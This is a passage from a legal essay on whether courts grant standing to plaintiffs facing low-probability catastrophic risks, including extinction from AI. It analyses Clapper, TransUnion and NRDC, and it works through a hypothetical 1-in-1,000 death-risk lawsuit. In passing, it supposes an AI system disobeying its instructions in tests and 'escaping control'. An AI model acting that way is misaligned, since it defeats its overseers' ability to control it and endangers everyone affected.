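Courts usually consider how likely a harm is and give little weight to its severity. Severity is irrelevant under the "certainly impending" test, and most judges treat "substantial risk" as a question of probability too. The exceptions are *Baur*, the footnote in *Massachusetts*, and the Fourth Circuit's suggestion that its 33% minimum might not apply outside data breaches. In the collider case, Wagner alleged that the Earth could be destroyed, but the severity of that harm did not help him establish standing.

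This is reasonable because a plaintiff can easily allege an enormous harm, and a large enough harm makes up for any low probability, as the attempts to put a price on extinction showed. But standing law already limits the harm a plaintiff can count. An injury has to be personal, so she can count only what she would lose herself. The most she could lose in an extinction is her own life, which she could also lose in a car crash. A judge could therefore give weight to the severity of death without having to value the human race.

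Ignoring severity leads to strange results. In *SuperValu*, a customer who found one fraudulent charge on his card had standing, but under a 33% minimum, a person with a 30% chance of being killed would not. A high threshold does limited harm if she can sue again when the danger is more imminent, as the paper manufacturer in *Fletcher v. Bealey* could. With extinction, evidence that meets the threshold might arrive only when it is too late to act on it.

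### Other people's choices

*Clapper* is the main source of the idea that harm is more speculative when it depends on people's decisions. Justice Alito would not guess how two officials would use their powers, but he was willing to rely on evidence of how far bees fly. The assumption is reasonable for a single official with a secret program. It is much weaker for large groups, as the census case showed, and it overstates the certainty of physical predictions. Whether a strangelet could destroy the Earth doesn't depend on anyone's decisions, but physicists still had to debate it.

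An AI catastrophe would involve both uncertainty about people's choices and uncertainty about facts that can be measured. A company chooses whether to release a system, and users choose what to do with it. The company can measure in tests how often the system disobeys its instructions, as a biologist can measure how far bees fly. None of the decisions in the table addresses how courts should classify evidence from such tests.

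Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, suggest that people suffer a harm when someone has unchecked power to put them at risk, even if no accident follows. They draw on a tradition in political theory that regards a slave as unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes, because the master could. They apply this idea to people in Chandler, Arizona, who objected in 2018 to Google's trials of self-driving taxis on their streets, including a man who said "I do not want to be their real-world mistake" after his son had nearly been hit.

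Alito treated the officials' discretion as a reason to doubt that the plaintiffs had an injury, whereas Maheshwari and Nyholm would regard being subject to that discretion as an injury. Federal courts are unlikely to adopt their view, because it would let anyone sue over any official's unused powers, and the Supreme Court already rejected a complaint about the mere existence of an Army surveillance program in *Laird*.

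Other people's choices can also prevent a plaintiff from showing redressability. Perry discusses a 1927 Wisconsin case in which two fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The court assumed that someone had wrongfully started the second fire, but it held the railroad that started the first liable for the whole loss because a wrongdoer should not escape liability by pointing to another. If the homeowner had instead gone to federal court beforehand for an injunction against the railroad alone, the judge would have asked whether the order would save the house. It would not have, because the other fire would still have destroyed it. OpenAI could therefore point to its competitors to oppose Hunt's request for an injunction, although a similar argument failed for the railroad when the homeowner sought damages.

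### Dangers that everyone shares

The idea that a shared risk is less personal comes from two older rules. Federal courts dismissed complaints from citizens whose only interest was in seeing the law obeyed, and under public nuisance law, public officials were responsible for dealing with dangers to the whole community. Judge Beezer used similar reasoning about nuclear war, and Judge Otake did so about AI in Hawaii.

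This reasoning fails to distinguish a shared injury from a shared opinion. The Supreme Court accepted in *Akins* that a widely shared harm can support standing. The same should hold for a risk, because a person's chance of dying doesn't shrink when others face the same risk. NRDC's members had standing even though ozone depletion puts everyone at risk.

A better argument for the rule is that most voters have a reason to act against a danger that threatens everyone, whereas a few people living beside a factory may need a judge to protect them from the majority. This argument applies to extinction up to a point, since voters can act before it happens. But many voters may not believe in the risk, and those who do can be as outnumbered as the factory's neighbors. Children and later generations, who are among those with the most to lose, cannot vote.

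### Someone left to sue

When judges refuse to hear a case about a risk, they often say that anyone who is injured can sue later. White told Lyons that a damages suit would test whether the chokehold was legal. Kavanaugh said in the tire-pressure case that people who were hurt could sue the carmakers, and he relied on the same idea in *TransUnion*. For most accidents this is a sound reason to wait. It was doubtful for Michael Buckley, who was not ill when he sued but would have had trouble tracing any later lung cancer to asbestos. It was also doubtful for the neighbors of a nuclear reactor, because a meltdown would bankrupt the owner they would have to sue.

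Damages can't deter a company from risking human extinction, because afterward there would be no plaintiffs to sue and no courts to hear them. Suppose a company runs a 1% risk of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. If damages are $10 million per death, its expected liability is $100 million, so it has a reason to spend money on safety. If the company runs a 1% risk of killing everyone, its expected liability for that outcome is zero. Its owners have other reasons to be careful, because they would die too.

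The Court has not made standing depend on whether someone can sue later. In both *Clapper* and *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, it said that the absence of any other plaintiff is not a reason to find standing. If a plaintiff argued that extinction would leave nobody to sue, she would show that a common justification for the rules does not apply to her case, but under these decisions she would still not be entitled to an exception.

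### A 1 in 1,000 chance of dying

Suppose a woman proves that a company's planned AI system gives her a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe within 20 years. That is 200 times the 1 in 200,000 risk in the methyl bromide case, and death is worse than a treatable cancer. She asks for an injunction and damages.

She passes the *NRDC* test immediately if the question is whether her own risk is large enough. She does not pass if NRDC won because two to four of its members were almost certain to get cancer. If all 490,274 members faced her risk, the expected number of deaths would be about 490. But such a catastrophe would kill either most of them or none, so the chance that at least one member would die might be hardly more than 1 in 1,000. People get skin cancer separately, so a large membership made at least one victim nearly certain.

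The D.C. Circuit would also apply the test from the tire-pressure case. If the company is creating most of the danger, she can show that it has substantially increased her risk. But she would probably fail to show that the resulting risk is a "substantial probability of harm," because Kavanaugh wanted courts to read that phrase very strictly.

Under *Clapper*, a judge would ask how she arrived at her figure. She might have multiplied a 50% chance that the company finishes the system, a 10% chance that the system escapes control, a 10% chance that nobody stops it in time, and a 20% chance that she is among the dead:

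0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

A harm with those odds is not "certainly impending", so she must rely on the looser wording in footnote 5, which requires concrete facts about each step. If the company has announced a release date, the first figure rises to nearly 100% and her risk doubles to 1 in 500. The company's own tests might support the second figure. The third depends on what governments and other companies do in an emergency, and a judge who followed Alito would probably reject her claim on that point. She might have lost even if Breyer had written for the majority, because 1 in 500 is hard to describe as a "reasonable probability" or a "high probability".

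Under *TransUnion*, whether a plaintiff with a 0.1% risk of death has standing depends first on the remedy she seeks. Her claim for damages would fail even if the risk were 99%, unless she has a separate injury. The Court left open whether her fear might count, but money she spends on precautions counts only if the risk is already substantial. Her request for an injunction meets the concreteness requirement because death is a physical harm. She must then show, as in *Clapper*, that the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial. A 23% chance did not persuade the majority in *TransUnion*, so a 0.1% chance is unlikely to be enough.

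If a plaintiff could prove a 40% chance of dying within two years, her risk would exceed even the Fourth Circuit's minimum, and she would have a strong case for standing to seek an injunction. The risk by itself would still not entitle her to damages.

### In defense of the present rules

The best argument for these rules is that judges are badly equipped to settle disputes about forecasts. Dario Amodei put the chance of AI's future going very badly at 25%, while a skeptic might put it at one in a million. A trial judge would have to choose between the parties' experts without any record of past catastrophes. In the tire-pressure case, the judges had years of accident data and still spent much of an opinion finding mistakes in the statistics.

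Allowing more suits would also give courts more chances to stop safe and valuable projects by mistake. Suppose 100 judges hear requests to stop one such project, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly granting the request. The chance that at least one judge grants it is about 63%. A single order forbidding a company to develop a system would stop the work everywhere, and patients waiting for a drug that the system might have found would have no say in the case.

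Elected officials can act on a risk without an injured plaintiff. Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents before any American reactor had caused a disaster. It can also tell an agency to require safety tests, and a state legislature can let the state's attorney general sue. Congress can commission studies, hear from people on every side and revise its decisions, while a court has to take the dispute as the parties present it.

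This defense is persuasive about who should decide whether to stop AI research, but less so about standing. Judges already rely on disputed forecasts, as the Supreme Court did in the census case, and they must predict whether irreparable harm is likely whenever someone asks for a preliminary injunction. A judge who finds the science too uncertain can hear the case and still refuse the order. Elected officials may also do nothing, and the Court's standing rules apply whether or not they act. The argument about competence is weakest when Congress has already made the difficult judgment. If a statute required a safety test, a judge could decide whether a company had skipped it without knowing the probability of extinction.
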